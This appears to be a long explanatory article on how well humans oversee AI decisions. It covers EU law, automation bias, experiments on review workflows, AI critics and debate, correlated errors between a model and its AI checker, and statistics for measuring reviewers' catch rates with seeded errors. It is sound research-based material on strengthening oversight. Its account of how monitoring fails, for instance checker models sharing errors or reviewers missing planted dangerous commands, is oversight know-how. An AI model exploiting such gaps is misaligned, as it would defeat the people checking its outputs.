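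Some systems escape these duties because a person is supposed to be in charge. Under Article 6, a system used for a sensitive purpose can fall outside the high-risk category if, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider itself makes this judgement before putting the system on the market. But software that only supports a decision can still sway the person making it, so Laux and Ruschemeier want providers to consider automation bias before claiming the exemption.

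### How would anyone prove a violation?

If an applicant believes that the bank's employee simply followed the software, one wrong refusal is weak evidence, because careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists usually need many decisions to show a bias, and that recreating a workplace as an experiment would probably cost too much for a lawsuit. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the records.

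Those records could help, because an employee who confirmed each refusal four seconds after opening it can't have read the files. But a ten-minute gap wouldn't prove that she had judged independently, or even that she was at her desk. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months, so someone who learns of a mistake much later may find the evidence gone.

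People sometimes can't agree on whether an output was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues, in which software selects candidates for interviews. Its provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%. Yet one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer may reasonably decide that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage, so the reviewer isn't bound by the provider's figure. If she accepts the list, a court would struggle to tell whether she showed automation bias or good judgement.

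### Do these laws make flawed systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people can't do the oversight these policies require. As a result, he says, the policies give governments a reason to use flawed algorithms but don't make those algorithms safe.

In a hypothetical case, an agency considers software that gets 10% of claims wrong, which it finds unacceptable. The supplier promises that caseworkers will catch eight of every ten errors, leaving 2%, so the agency buys it. In practice, the caseworkers catch only three in ten, leaving 7%, plus any correct decisions they change to wrong ones. The agency would have rejected a system with that error rate, and it bought this one only because it expected the review to catch most errors.

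Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their planned human oversight works before they rely on it. Without that evidence, an agency couldn't use human review to justify an AI system. At present, someone harmed by a bad decision usually has to show that the review failed.

The EDPS agrees with much of the diagnosis, and its briefing lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. One is that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The EDPS warns that organisations may test software less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its errors. Another is that a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS thinks the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone, and put effective oversight in place. It still regards review as one safeguard among several, and calls for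 reviewers to have enough time, proper training and freedom to override the system without fear. The briefing offers no legal interpretation, so a company that ignores its recommendations doesn't necessarily break the law.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue instead that if the AI Act requires oversight to be effective, a court could find that an organisation with a powerless or overloaded reviewer has broken the law. The Act would then do some of what Green wants. They suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They think the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that lawmakers would require such costly tests for every high-risk system.

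The evidence shows that people can sometimes review AI outputs effectively. After alerts, German radiologists found cancers in images they had first read as clear, and fact-checkers improved when they saw quotations without a verdict. Other reviewers missed most of the errors. Because results vary so much, an agency can learn which kind of reviewer it has only by testing, which makes Green's proposal more persuasive than his general claim about what people can do. The agency should also compare the result with its previous process, because officials made mistakes before they had software. If that process was worse, requiring perfect oversight would keep it in place.

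Article 22 also provides for a kind of review that Green's objection affects less. When the GDPR permits an automated decision under its contract or consent exceptions, the person concerned can ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. An applicant who writes that the bank has confused her with someone of the same name tells the reviewer where to look. This helps only people who know about the decision and are confident enough to complain. The AI Act will help a little with awareness by requiring deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

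*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes how American states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are writing rules for public-sector AI that require inventories, impact assessments and human review. Spatola, a social psychologist, worries that policymakers will assume that a person who is present is exercising judgement. In his research, people given direct answers relied on AI more over time and later missed even obvious errors. He therefore wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system.

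### The moral crumple zone

When review fails, the reviewer's name is on the decision. Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

One of her examples, as the EDPS recounts, is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They didn't recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots lacked adequate training to handle such a situation without the automation. Calling the crash "pilot error" describes the last few minutes correctly but leaves out the earlier decisions that put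 the pilots in that position.

Responsibility can also be shared. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that this distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's system had not done enough to ensure that she was supervising the car.

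Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act impose duties on companies and public bodies, and neither makes the reviewer personally liable. An employer could still use its compliance records against her by showing that it trained her, warned her about automation bias and gave her a button to override the system. If it also gave her only 80 seconds per case, those records make her look careless even though she didn't have time to review the case properly. The EDPS recommends asking why the system and its procedures allowed the failure before asking why the person didn't stop it.

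Some reviewers are still responsible for the errors they let through. The Delaware lawyer who filed false citations had both the means and the authority to correct them. The benefits officer had the same formal power to correct mistakes, but her manager set a workload of 80 decisions a day, which limited how many files she could read.

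## Which changes to a workflow make review better?

The benefits officer who has to make 80 decisions a day mostly needs fewer of them. Her agency could also change when she sees the AI's answer, what warnings come with it, who else looks at the case, and which cases reach her. Researchers have tested several of these changes, and some that sound sensible had little or no effect.

### Judging first

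A reviewer who judges first records her own answer before seeing the AI's, and may then change hers. This is meant to protect independent judgement, because the AI's answer can't anchor an answer she has already given. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person think.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI helped them, identifying the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table gives the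 share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove.

| | When the AI was wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on the same meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. When the AI was right, people in the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately (calculated from the table).

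The 27% is an average over the three designs, which didn't differ significantly, so making people wait half a minute may have helped as much as making them judge first. Participants also tended to do better against wrong advice in the designs they trusted and liked less. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, it raised their accuracy on the whole task, including the replacement, from 2% to 11%. Other participants' accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

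Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no benefit from having participants answer before they saw the AI's advice. The researchers recruited 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set its advice to be right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the advice before hearing each sound. The other half listened, answered, saw the advice and answered again.

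Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there equalled the share of errors caught. Participants who saw the advice first caught 65% of the errors, and those who judged first caught 52%, about the rate expected from guessing. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse.

### Why did judging first not help the doctors?

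The doctors in the judging-first group could tell normal heart sounds from abnormal ones, so worthless first answers don't explain the result. Their unaided accuracy held steady across the four blocks, and in the last three it was higher than accuracy with the advice. They had often recorded the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

The doctors' confidence in those first answers did fall, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the doctors questioned themselves rather than the AI because they had been told it was 96% accurate. Given that information, their response was reasonable, since it often makes sense to defer to an AI that is usually right. They were never told during the experiment that the 96% no longer held.

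The meals may also have been easier to reconsider than the sounds. The simulated AI's errors were overlooked ingredients, which people could spot by looking at the plate again, while a doctor who doubted the AI could only replay the same ambiguous sound. The meal experiment also had more room for improvement, because people who saw the suggestions immediately were right only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. The doctors who saw the advice first did much better than that. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

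The last block is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and the researchers had paired each sound in the block with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction. This may have affected the two groups differently. The lack of any overall benefit is a more reliable result, and it fits several others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the AI's influence on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial without AI in which forcing didn't reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some research suggests that forcing can even make automation bias worse.

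When the AI is usually right, asking reviewers to judge first may only delay good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4 that scored close to 90% on its own. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they judged first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they started with the AI's answer. The three-point gap between the two orders could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians scored about nine points higher when they started with the AI's answer.

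The same trial showed that a reviewer's answer can also influence the AI's. In the judging-first group, clinicians gave the AI their own answers along with the case and asked for an independent analysis. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. A reviewer may then mistake the AI's repetition of her answer for independent agreement, so the workflow has to hide her answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from her.

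A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's output forms an independent judgement, but she won't necessarily stand by it. An organisation that keeps only her final answer may lose the benefit. If it keeps both her initial and final answers, it can ask someone else to look at the case when the two differ. The drawback is that the reviewer must do the full work every time, though this may help to preserve her skills.

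### Warnings and traffic lights

A nudge tries to make the reviewer more careful where care is needed, without changing the order of work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI were asked to diagnose six written cases. As in the earlier Pakistani trial, the physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

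Half the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light depended on the average of confidence ratings that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

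Physicians with the cues scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it averaged about 15 points in those cases.

The trial didn't test the two cues separately, although they give the physician different information. A general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can make her more or less suspicious but can't show her which recommendation to doubt. The light can, because it summarises a second opinion from other models on that case. It is only as reliable as those models, which may detect errors that researchers planted more easily than errors ChatGPT makes by itself. If all three models make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light on a wrong answer.

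The wording of a general warning affects how well it works. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute described the same error rate to people in a medical task either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. People were less likely to adopt the AI's bias when the risk was emphasised. Telling reviewers that software is "96% accurate", in a statement like the one the doctors got before the heart sounds, may therefore be the wrong way to introduce it.

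Anything that appears to support an AI's answer can lead reviewers to accept it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help, and helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. When the advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, versus 34% without one, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, versus 92%. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, since they may have accompanied the more plausible errors. Still, because the mere presence of a reference is persuasive, a workflow that displays a source should make the reviewer read the relevant passage.

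Nudges take reviewers almost no time, so they appeal to organisations that won't accept a slower process. However, they don't supply missing evidence or knowledge, and if a light is usually green, reviewers may learn to stop reading.

### Blind second reading

In breast screening, AI can serve as a third reader without influencing the two human readers. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. Scans with the software's highest risk score went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared them, and the radiologists could see what the software had marked only at that meeting. This arrangement makes sense because wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the earlier experiment.

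Three readings cost more than two, and Britain is short of radiologists, so researchers there have asked whether AI could replace one of the readers. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this on old scans from 45,602 women at two London centres, with more than three years of follow-up. They kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with one from software made by Google, where some of the authors work. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases that needed it under each centre's rules, mostly those where the first reader and the software disagreed.

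After arbitration, one reader plus the AI did no worse than two readers. They detected 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0%, and correctly cleared 96.8% of women without cancer, compared with 96.5%. The detection rates look low because they count cancers that appeared up to three years later. The number of ordinary readings halved, but arbitrations, which take much longer than a single reading, rose by 53%, so the total time spent fell by less than half.

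The arbitrators were in effect reviewing the AI, and they were much better at dismissing its false alarms than at recognising when it was right. Arbitration spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall, but it also dismissed most of the extra cancers the AI had helped flag. Before arbitration, one reader and the AI together flagged 32% of the cancers that later came to light between screening rounds, about twice as many as two human readers did. After arbitration, the figures were 9% for one reader with the AI and 6% for two human readers.

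The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. Some of these decisions are easy to defend, because in 36 of the 84 women for whom experts had recorded the tumour's position, the software had correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong place. In another 24, it had marked the tumour and nothing else. Warren and colleagues think that software which explained its marks better might persuade arbitrators in cases like these, but it might also persuade them when it was wrong.

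The Swedish trial that sent only the riskiest scans to two radiologists also showed them the software's marks, so their reading wasn't blind. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results for 105,934 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less frequent with AI, but this could be chance, since the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The result did meet the trial's aim of showing that screening with AI wasn't appreciably worse.

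Seeing the AI's marks therefore isn't always harmful, at least when the software is accurate and the readers are specialists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) covered 13 studies and 1.03 million screenings, and found that screening with AI detected about as many cancers and led to about as many recalls as ordinary double reading. A trial of AI-aided screening in England, called EDITH, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

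### Critique and debate

A reviewer can also get help from a second AI. In critique, a model lists possible flaws in an output and the reviewer decides which are real. Checking a reported flaw is easier than searching for one, and the list can partly make up for gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022) reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques.

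Critics also report flaws that don't exist. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested a critic for code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it invented some. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Like the arbitrators in breast screening, they contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms.

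Everett and colleagues tested a system in which the clinician and the AI each analyse a case. The system then sets out where they agree and disagree and comments on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Among clinicians who gave their own judgement first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. An earlier trial gave doctors the same cases and an ordinary version of GPT-4, and found no significant improvement. The structured comparison may explain the difference, but only a trial that randomly assigned doctors to one version or the other could show this.

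In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. This is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because the opponent has a reason to attack them. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues asked people questions about a long text they hadn't had time to read and gave them human-written arguments for the right and wrong answers. The arguments didn't make people more accurate, though selected passages from the text did. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. They report that human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who had no debate.

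Those judges depended on the debaters for nearly everything they knew about the story, but a reviewer at work can usually read the source material. In the fact-checking experiment, where raters could search the web, seeing two opposing arguments didn't make them more accurate. Debate looks most promising where the reviewer can't examine the evidence herself because it is secret, very long or too technical. Otherwise, it adds two arguments to what she has to read.

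### When the second model shares the error

Organisations have begun to use one AI to check another without waiting for such evidence. In *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, Woollacott (2026) reports on a survey of British business leaders who do this, even though 56% of those surveyed had made a major decision based on AI output that turned out to be wrong or misleading.

The danger is that the checker makes the same mistake. In 2025, Goel and colleagues studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the researchers measured how far agreement exceeds what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. In its simplest form, the measure is

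(*observed agreement* − *expected agreement*) / (1 − *expected agreement*).

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 94%, the measure is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. They disagree on the other 6% of questions, so each is wrong alone on 3% and both are wrong on 7%. Comparing their answers therefore exposes three in ten of the first model's errors, instead of the nine in ten it would expose if the errors were independent, even though the second model is equally accurate in both cases.

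Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. Similar training data and methods are likely among the reasons. The programmers who worked separately in the 1980s also made mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

To choose a critic, an organisation can test candidates on errors its main model has made and count how many each one catches. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues for much the same audit of clinicians and language models. A critic from another developer may help, but a calculation or a check against an official register is better where available, because it doesn't depend on what any language model has learned.

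### Fewer cases and smaller ones

All these designs take time, and some add to the reviewer's work. The remaining measures reduce the load or spread it differently, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Measure | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers for high-risk cases, fewer for the rest | Tested | Randomised trial in Swedish breast screening |
| Automated pre-checks | Partly tested | Anthropic's check blocked far more planted dangerous commands than people did |
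| Smaller outputs, or related changes grouped in one review | Recommended | Developers say small pieces are easier to check |
| Limits on cases per hour, breaks and rotation | Recommended | Indirect evidence from fatigue and time pressure |
| Human approval for irreversible actions | Recommended | No trial of the rule itself |
| A reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval | Recommended | No trial of the rule itself |

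Mitchell and colleagues recommend most of these changes for people who supervise agents. Before review, software should check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether the totals add up or a cited document exists. Software doesn't get tired, and the reviewer can focus on the rest. But she may assume a draft that passed these checks is sound, so the review screen should list what the software checked and what it didn't.

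Smaller outputs are easier to understand, but splitting work into pieces requires more approvals, and Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the related changes together. The right size is probably the largest piece a reviewer can still explain to someone else.

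Experiments give less support than one might expect for limiting the number of cases a reviewer handles per hour. Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. The better argument for a limit is that an officer with 80 seconds per case can't read a file that takes 20 minutes to read, even if she has no automation bias.

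Having people review only the cases the AI is unsure about saves the most work, but it misses errors the AI makes confidently. Sorting cases by how much harm an error would do avoids this problem, because an organisation can usually tell that a decision is irreversible without knowing whether it is correct. Sorting by risk may also keep reviewers alert, because errors will make up a larger share of the cases they see if the sorting works.

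### A worked example: decisions on housing benefit

Suppose an agency uses AI to draft 400 decisions a week on housing benefit. In 240 of them the AI proposes to pay the claim in full, and in 160 it proposes to refuse or cut it. The agency could organise the review like this:

1. Software recalculates the sums, checks that every document the draft mentions is in the file, and sends back drafts that fail.
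2. Every proposed refusal or cut goes to a caseworker, because a family without rent money may lose its home before it can appeal. Payments in full go out unread, except for a random one in ten.
3. The caseworker sees the full file, with the passages the AI considers relevant marked, but no draft. She answers the questions that decide the claim, such as who lives in the home and what they earn, and records a decision. The AI never sees her answers.
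4. Software compares her decision with the draft. If they agree, the decision goes out. If they differ, another caseworker decides from the file. She sees which question is in dispute but not which answer came from the AI.
5. The agency bases each caseworker's quota on the 20 minutes it takes to read a file, and never counts disagreements against her.

The fact-checking experiment supports showing passages without a verdict, and sending disagreements to someone else follows the practice in breast screening. Nobody has tested hiding which answer came from the AI, or using all these changes together. Hiding the source might help because the second caseworker would have to weigh the evidence and couldn't simply side with the computer or her colleague.

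The fourth step makes the biggest difference. Suppose 16 of the 160 proposed refusals and cuts are wrong, and the first caseworker disagrees with 10 of these and with 14 of the 144 that are right. If her decision always prevailed, 6 errors would remain and she would add 14, for a total of 20, compared with 16 if there were no review. If a second caseworker settles the 24 disputes and is right in four fifths of them, she corrects 8 of the 10 errors and wrongly changes about 3 of the 14 correct drafts, which leaves about 11 errors. Four fifths may be optimistic, because disputed cases are harder than average. But the review still removes more errors than it adds as long as the second caseworker is right in at least 59% of disputes.

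The work takes about 69 hours a week: 53 for the refusals and cuts, 8 for the disputes and 8 for the sample of payments. One officer making 80 decisions a day would clear all 400 drafts in 40 hours. Proper review therefore takes this agency roughly 70% more staff time, even though most claims go out unread.

The design is weakest on those unread payments. Claimants who are underpaid will often complain, but those who are overpaid may not notice until the agency demands the money back. The weekly sample includes only 24 payments, so an error that affects one payment in 100 would usually take about a month to appear once. The agency could enlarge the sample for the first few months. It could also plant some deliberate errors among the refusals to test whether its caseworkers really do disagree with 10 out of 16 wrong drafts.

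## How can an organisation tell whether its review works?

The housing agency's plan depends on how many wrong drafts its caseworkers notice, and the agency can work out in advance how good they need to be. As with the 100 outputs in the first example, review helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, and every override replaces the AI's answer with its opposite, that means

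*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If an AI is wrong on 5% of outputs, and reviewers catch half of its errors but wrongly override 5% of its correct answers, they correct 2.5% of outputs and spoil 4.75%. The error rate rises from 5% to 7.25%. With the same catch rate, they could wrongly override no more than about 2.6% of correct answers if they were to keep the error rate from rising.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI tool is right for 90% of patients and doctors are right for 80%. If their errors are unrelated and the doctors override the tool whenever they disagree with it, they correct its mistakes in 8% of cases and replace its correct answers with wrong ones in 18%. The final results are 80% accurate, which is worse than using the tool alone. To do better, the doctors would have to know which disagreements to act on, and the article expresses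 doubt that they can.

The sum changes if some errors do more harm than others. Let *M* be the harm done by an AI error that gets through, and *S* the harm done by spoiling a correct answer. Review reduces total harm if *e* × *c* × *M* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f* × *S*. For the reviewers who correct 2.5% and spoil 4.75%, this means *M* must be more than 1.9 times *S*. (The gain also has to be worth the reviewers' time.)

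An organisation should do this calculation separately for each kind of output. If an AI classifies a mammogram as clear, a correct override may save a life, and a wrong one leads to a needless recall. If it classifies the mammogram as suspicious, a correct override only spares a woman the recall, and a wrong one may leave a cancer undetected. The same reviewer, with the same two rates, could therefore do a lot of good on the first kind of output and cause harm on the second.

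### Spotting an error and being ready to object

Reviewers can improve the balance by raising their sensitivity (their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones), and sometimes just by objecting less. An organisation can calculate the effect of each using signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues propose as a framework for human oversight.

The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look fine and some correct answers look odd. The reviewer objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and her response bias depends on where she sets the threshold.

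In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, and sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*).

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors with a false override rate of 5% therefore has a *d′* of 1.64. The table shows what happens if she reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and moves her threshold but keeps this sensitivity.

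| Her threshold | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 1% | 125 | 95 | 470 |
| Medium | 50% | 5% | 250 | 475 | 725 |
| Low | 80% | 21% | 400 | 1,995 | 2,095 |

The reviewer reduces the total number of errors only when she uses the high threshold, even though she catches the fewest AI errors that way. A manager who told her to be more vigilant would make the results worse. But if each AI error did 100 times as much harm as a correct answer she spoiled, the low threshold would be the best of the three.

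In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters' sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.85 without help, about 1.18 when they saw quotations, and about 0.95 when they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Compared with no help, the full output mostly made raters less ready to object and hardly improved their sensitivity. These figures are rough because they pool many people and sentences.

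### Why override rates mislead

To calculate sensitivity, an organisation needs both the catch rate (*c*) and the false override rate (*f*). Most have only a log of what reviewers approved and rejected, which gives the override rate, *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate. If an AI is wrong on 5% of outputs, a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers has an override rate of about 5%, the same as someone who rejects every twentieth output without looking at it.

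A high rate of agreement can be equally misleading. The technology site DevStyler reports that in one of Utah's pilots for AI prescription renewals, the company must show more than 98% agreement between its AI and the physicians who review the first 250 requests, and then 99% over the next 1,000. Physicians who approved everything unread would produce 100% agreement. More worryingly, physicians who caught only some of the errors could also pass both tests. If the AI were wrong on 3% of requests and physicians caught 30% of those errors, roughly the share caught in the AI-drafted messages to patients, agreement would be about 99.1%.

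Changes in the override rate are no easier to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system that introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have become more deferential, and the researchers leave both explanations open. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients differed a great deal, at least one of these groups was making many mistakes, but an organisation couldn't tell which from the rates alone.

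Later scans are of limited help. Only 3.8% of the patients scanned with AI had another scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't found, a radiologist and the software both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

### What 32,501 scans can and can't show

An organisation can learn much more if experts settle the disagreements. Researchers at Northwell Health, in New York, did this for 32,501 scans that radiologists had read with the help of similar software. Iversen (2026) reports in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* that the radiologists and the software disagreed on about 2% of scans. Specialists in chest imaging re-examined these scans and sided with the radiologist on 88.7%. The published percentages imply roughly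 the following counts.

| Disagreement | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot, radiologist saw none | 149 | 25 |
| Radiologist found a clot, AI flagged none | 486 | 55 |
| Total | 635 | 80 |

The radiologists corrected about eight AI errors for every correct answer they changed to a wrong one, so they easily met the break-even condition. Settling the disagreements is enough to test this condition, because a reviewer who agrees with the AI changes nothing. The specialists may have favoured their fellow radiologists, but they would have had to be wrong very often to change the result.

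These counts can't give a catch rate, because the specialists re-examined only scans where the radiologist had disagreed with the software. Every AI error they confirmed was therefore one the radiologist had already caught, so the calculated rate would be 100% even for careless reviewers.

The same gap affects the study's most impressive figure, that radiologists using the AI detected 99.2% of clots. The counts imply that either the software or the radiologists found about 3,125 clots, of which the radiologists missed 25. The 99.2% leaves out any clots that both missed in the roughly 29,000 scans they agreed were clear. If one in 100 of those scans contained a clot, the radiologists detected only about 91% of clots. Nothing suggests that the true figure is that low, but the disagreements between the software and the radiologists can't rule it out.

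The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites this study to argue that human oversight was valuable for the rare, hard cases that people caught, not for routine agreement. The radiologists did catch hundreds of clots that the software missed. But nobody re-examined the routine cases where the radiologists and the software agreed, and a reviewer who had stopped looking would do the most damage there.

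### Planting known errors

Experts could look for unnoticed errors by redoing a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, preferably without seeing the earlier answers. This is the most direct method, but it is slow when errors are rare. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, the experts have to redo about 2,000 to find 20 errors. An organisation can measure the catch rate with much less work by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the items under review.

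For more than twenty years, airports have tested baggage screeners with software that occasionally adds the image of a gun or a bomb to an X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software shows her that it was a test. If she lets the bag through, the software shows her what she missed. The threat exists only on her screen, so the test endangers nobody, and the airport gets a running record of how many of these threats its screeners notice.

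The housing agency could adapt this as follows:

1. Staff collect old drafts in which the AI really made a mistake. In one, it refused a claim because of a salary shown on a March payslip, and overlooked a letter showing that the claimant lost her job in June.
2. Two experts confirm that the draft was wrong and that the file contains what a caseworker needs to discover this.
3. Staff give the case a new name and number and put it in the queue. The agency's caseworkers don't see drafts, so staff keep the AI's original highlighting, which draws attention to the payslip and not to the letter.
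4. They also add old cases in which the experts found the draft correct, to measure the false override rate. Otherwise a caseworker who disagreed with everything would look perfect.
5. The caseworker decides the case, and software stops the decision before it leaves the agency.
6. The agency counts a catch only if she disagreed for the right reason, and then tells her how she did.

Suppose the agency plants four errors a week, and caseworkers catch 12 of the 20 planted in the first five weeks. The best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78% (a 95% confidence interval). The agency can't yet tell whether its caseworkers miss most errors or catch three quarters of them. After about a year it has planted 200 errors, and if caseworkers have caught 120, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%.

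The agency therefore shouldn't use a few weeks of results to rank individual caseworkers, because the ranking would mostly reflect luck. It can pool everyone's results to judge the workflow, and compare the catch rate before and after it changes a screen or a quota.

### Are seeded errors a fair test?

Seeded errors may be easier to notice than real ones. Errors that staff invent tend to be obvious, and Anthropic's planted commands were deliberately so. Real errors from the past are better, but the agency knows only about the ones somebody noticed. Errors that people and the AI both make are the hardest to collect, and Shi and colleagues found many of them even among raters who hadn't seen the AI's answers. The catch rate for seeded errors therefore probably overstates the share of real errors that reviewers catch. To correct for this, experts can redo a small random sample of accepted cases,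 add any errors they find to the collection, and report the catch rate for each type of error separately.

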